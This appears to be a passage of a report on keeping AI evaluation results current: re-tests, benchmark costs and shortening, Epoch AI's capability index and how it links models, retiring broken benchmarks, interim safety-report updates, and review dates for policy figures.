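Disclosure lets readers know that a result is old, but checking whether it still holds takes a re-test, which needn't repeat the whole study. In the invented example, the newer model got 31 of 40 cases right, or 78%, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The old model's 55% falls below that range, so it doesn't describe the newer model, but 40 cases are too few to measure the newer model's accuracy precisely.

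Iacono suggests re-testing the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as borderline or safety-critical ones. This makes a small re-test more sensitive, but its score can't stand in for a score on all the cases. Iacono acknowledges that we don't yet know whether such re-tests predict the result of a full repeat.

There is better evidence for shortening established benchmarks. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), researchers cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. They could do this because results from many earlier models showed which questions were most informative. A hospital with 400 new cases has no earlier results to use in this way.

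Tests of AI agents are much harder to shorten, because each task is long and its result varies from run to run. Hugging Face reports that the best method cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for tests with fixed questions and answers. Running nine models through nine benchmarks once for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an independent comparison of agents, cost about $40,000, and eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000. The extra runs matter because, on one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

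Testing a model once cost about $4,400 on average on the leaderboard. In Epoch AI data, 13 reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, or one about every seven and a half weeks. At that rate, testing each new record-holder would cost about $30,000 a year with one run per model, or $245,000 with eight. The real cost would be higher, because the best models tend to be expensive. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a 2025 talk, puts the cost of thorough and timely testing of new capabilities at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

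Waiting makes a test cheaper, but the result no longer describes the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Hugging Face gives a price of $2,829 for running one frontier model on a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks. Reaching the same score might cost $280 to $570 in a year, but by then the frontier will have risen by about 14 ECI points. A team with a fixed budget can thus always afford to test at the frontier level of a year or so earlier, which may partly explain why so many papers do.

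### Trials that can change models

A randomised trial is too slow and expensive to repeat for every model release. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, did something similar by adding and dropping drugs under one protocol.

The protocol for a chatbot trial would specify in advance which event triggers a switch to a new model, such as a change in the product's default model. The researchers would keep recruiting controls throughout and compare each model only with those from the same months. Otherwise they might credit the new model with an improvement that came from people getting better at using chatbots.

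If a trial switches models halfway without recruiting more people, each model gets half the participants, and the margin of error for each grows by about 40%. Researchers could combine the two halves to estimate the average effect of having a chatbot, but that average would describe neither model. This design suits questions about people, such as whether patients leave out symptoms, better than questions about a particular model's accuracy.

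### How the ECI links models that took different tests

The ECI compares models that share no tests by way of other models that bridge the gap. Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, each with a slope (α) of 0.1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | Not tested | 50% |

Rearranging the index's formula gives the distance between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

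C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

The middle model's score of 88% on the easy benchmark puts it 20 points above that benchmark, and its 27% on the hard one puts it 10 points below, so the hard benchmark is 30 points more difficult. A model that scores 50% is level with its benchmark, so the new model is 30 points ahead of the old one.

In practice nobody knows the slopes beforehand and the scores are noisy, so Epoch AI estimates everything together:

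1. It collects scores for 264 models on 59 benchmarks.
2. It puts the scores on a common scale, where 0 is what a model would get by guessing and 1 is the highest score possible. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its main tiers, so the most a model could get was 57%. A score of 40% there becomes about 70%.
3. It takes each model's best result on each benchmark, whatever the settings.
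4. It searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best explain all the scores at once.
5. It stretches the scale to fit the fixed scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The index gives a range for each model. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8 that overlaps almost completely with GPT-5.5 Pro's. Both are clearly far ahead of GPT-4o, but the index can't be used to tell which of the two is better.

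Because of step 3, the index describes what a model can do at its best. The same model may perform much worse with reasoning off.

Old scores can also change, because every new result goes into the same calculation. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes these changes as slight. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in the April 2026 data that Gringras and Salahshoor used and 141.8 in a later version. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should still give the date of the data.

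The index's single number hides differences in models' strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared the scores predicted by an early version of the index with the actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Even so, for benchmarks with more than 25 results, the predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores.

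The index can also be checked against METR's time horizons. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to a rough doubling of the time horizon when the index came out. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 130 days, and METR's own estimate is 129. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's results are one of the 59 benchmarks in the index.

### Who supplies the scores

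According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch runs 13 of the index's 59 benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' reports for the other 14. Developers choose which scores to report, but those 14 are mostly old tests such as MMLU, which help place the weaker models. For frontier models, the index relies mainly on scores from people who don't sell the models.

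Epoch AI's capability index depends on rather few organizations. Google DeepMind paid for the research behind it, and two of the paper's five authors work there, although Epoch AI's *Overview* states that Epoch AI has full rights over the index. The code is public, and the calculation takes little compute. In its original form, it ran in a few seconds. If Epoch AI stopped, another group could take over the calculation at once, but it would also have to pay for new tests and persuade the outside leaderboards to keep going. One of these, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, has already paused tests of new models while it works to make its results more reliable.

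Coverage is another weakness. Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models, so it has fewer results for the smaller ones that many people use. Its *Domain-specific ECI* adds separate indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity, but not for education, medicine or law. Gringras and Salahshoor found the largest median gap in education.

Even an organisation that specialises in current data can leave an old number on its website. The *Overview* still gives the number of benchmarks as 41, but the list has 59. The list stays up to date because the software that calculates the index also generates the list.

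### Benchmarks with new questions

A continuous index needs benchmarks that still separate the best models, and one way to get them is to keep changing the questions. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so testers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. If a model solves 80% of the older problems and 60% of the newer ones, it may have memorised some of the older ones, though the newer problems may also be harder.

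Adding new contest problems to a benchmark deals with leaked questions and takes little effort, because the problems are already written. It doesn't stop the top scores from bunching together, as they have on LiveBench, unless the new questions also get harder.

Adding new questions to a benchmark makes scores from different dates hard to compare. The cleanest solution is to run the old models on the new questions, but that is impossible once a developer has retired those models. Epoch AI treats a major revision as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty. For example, the two versions of FrontierMath are separate entries in its index, and if a model has been tested on both, only the newer result counts.

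### Retiring a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a formal way to withdraw benchmarks that are no longer useful. They list seven reasons for withdrawal: saturation, leaked questions, unbalanced data, wrong answers, obsolete tasks, assumptions that no longer hold, and changes in what words or labels mean. They set no numerical limits and expect practice to develop through precedent, as case law does.

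Retiring a benchmark has three stages. Its makers, or a public body if the makers no longer maintain it, first assess whether all or part of it has failed. They then publish a report with the reasons, an alternative and guidance on how to treat old scores. Finally, they notify users through the channels where the benchmark first appeared. Makers who disagree with a public body can appeal, and researchers can still use the old version for historical work, as an index like the ECI would need to. A retired benchmark would then carry a dated mark, as a retracted paper does.

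A fictional sample notice gives users of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, six months to move to SWE-bench Verified. It uses real findings from a review that filtered out 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks it checked. OpenAI later found faulty checks in many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, so the replacement would have needed its own notice.

The paper suggests that the EU's AI Office could keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous abilities, and that developers who sell models in the EU would have to update their reports when the office adds a benchmark. That would give developers a reason to stop advertising scores on broken tests, but compiling the list would take staff who could otherwise be testing models.

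### Official reports between editions

Governments can also publish their own assessments more often. The International AI Safety Report, backed by about 30 countries, first came out in January 2025. By autumn, its chair and lead writers had concluded that one edition a year was too slow. They published a shorter Key Update on 15 October, the first of two before the next full edition, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *First key update* (2025).

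Their article in Transformer reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. The length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time had grown from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. A minister who relied on the January edition in October would have missed both changes.

The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The October update had therefore cut the longest gap between assessments from about a year to under nine months. At the recent rate of progress, capabilities rise by about 4 ECI points in the time saved. The shorter gap helps, but figures from an update go out of date as quickly as any others.

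An update is easier to produce than a full edition because it covers only what has changed. But readers who look for "the report" may find the older, longer document. Nobody seems to have checked whether officials cite the update or the full edition, although policy databases would make the citations fairly easy to count.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in 2025. Gringras and Salahshoor describe its approach as following the trajectory across models and treating any one benchmark result as a snapshot. The advantage over a list of scores is that a rising line gives readers a reason to expect that its last point will soon be too low.

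### Funding, permission and shared data

Some researchers can't afford or aren't allowed to test the newest models, and better habits won't change that. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders include API access in grants. Without it, they warn, independent groups may be left with the older models that companies offer for free. Grants would also have to leave the choice of model open, since a proposal that names the best model of 2026 could commit the team to using it in 2028. Grant funding wouldn't help research that has no grant, and the audit didn't record how much of the literature falls into that group.

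The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose for safety researchers would cost companies little money, but it would be hard to tell those researchers apart from people who only claim to be doing research.

Companies could also keep retired versions available so that researchers can test old and new models on the same cases. This takes computing hardware that could serve paying customers, which is probably why outsiders can't count on continued access.

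Open licences let one team build on another's results, but Epoch AI's open licence covers only its own data. Data from outside projects have separate terms, and the benchmark questions belong to their creators. An analyst who wants to republish the whole collection therefore has to read more than one licence.

Permission is of limited use if the published result is only a single percentage. A Hugging Face article describes companies, academics, auditors and journalists paying for overlapping tests because they cannot reuse one another's detailed results. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format for those details and software that converts existing records into it. Dozens of contributors had added results by April 2026. The Hugging Face article argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. That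 is plausible for agent tests, which are costly and hard to shorten, but the claim is not based on a measurement.

### Review dates in policy documents

A policy document can carry a review date just as a paper can, and the date needn't be arbitrary. It should fall before AI is likely to reach the level at which the decision would change. On METR's measure:

days until review = doubling time × log₂(task length that matters / current time horizon) − age of the measurement

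Suppose a ministry's policy assumes that AI succeeds less than half the time on eight-hour software tasks, and the best measurement, now two months old, is a time horizon of two hours. At METR's rate, the horizon would double twice, to eight hours, in 258 days. Sixty of those days have passed, leaving 198. At the fastest doubling time in METR's confidence interval, 148 days would remain, so a careful ministry would review the policy within five months.

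The formula works only where someone has measured a trend, and trends can break. GPT-6 Astra was much better at solving problems without written reasoning than the earlier trend implied. Certain events should therefore also prompt a review, and Iacono suggests the release of a major successor to the tested model, the tested model's retirement, or a material change in its tools.

Somebody also has to carry out the review. California's law names a department to do it, whereas the OECD seems to have let its own review date pass. Under a stricter rule, the figure would lapse on the review date unless an official confirmed it. This would prevent figures from going out of date unnoticed, but it could also leave a document with no figure, and an official under pressure might confirm the old one without checking it. A review takes little work when nothing has changed, so a named person and a date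 are probably enough for most documents.

### What faster evidence costs

Much of the newest evidence reaches the public before anyone has reviewed it. Iacono proposes that authors post a dated preprint with their data, add re-tests to it as new versions, and focus the journal article on the conclusions they expect to last. Readers would get current figures early and a careful assessment later. They would also see more mistakes, because a preprint can have a poor design or test an old model, and a journalist who covers it may never return for the reviewed version.

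Preprint servers are under strain as well. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its statement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that they rose again in October, to 42,152. Few academic teams finish more than two evaluations a month, so the cap probably delays little of this research. It would matter more to a group that published a separate short paper on every new model. That is another reason to add re-tests to an existing preprint, if arXiv doesn't count new versions towards the limit.

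Faster estimates also rely more on developers, who have the only scores on the day a model comes out. Developers have been disclosing less about their models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates this disclosure, fell from 58 to 40 in its latest edition, according to figures Gringras and Salahshoor cite from Stanford's *AI Index*. An analyst can use a developer's score for the first few weeks, label it as the developer's, and replace it when an independent result appears.

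Finally, each time researchers change the model, the questions or the settings, they make it harder to tell how much of a new result is progress. Running the old and new versions side by side for a while solves this, and it doesn't take many models. In the three-model example, one model with scores on both tests was enough to connect the other two, though with only one, any error in its scores would carry over into the comparison.
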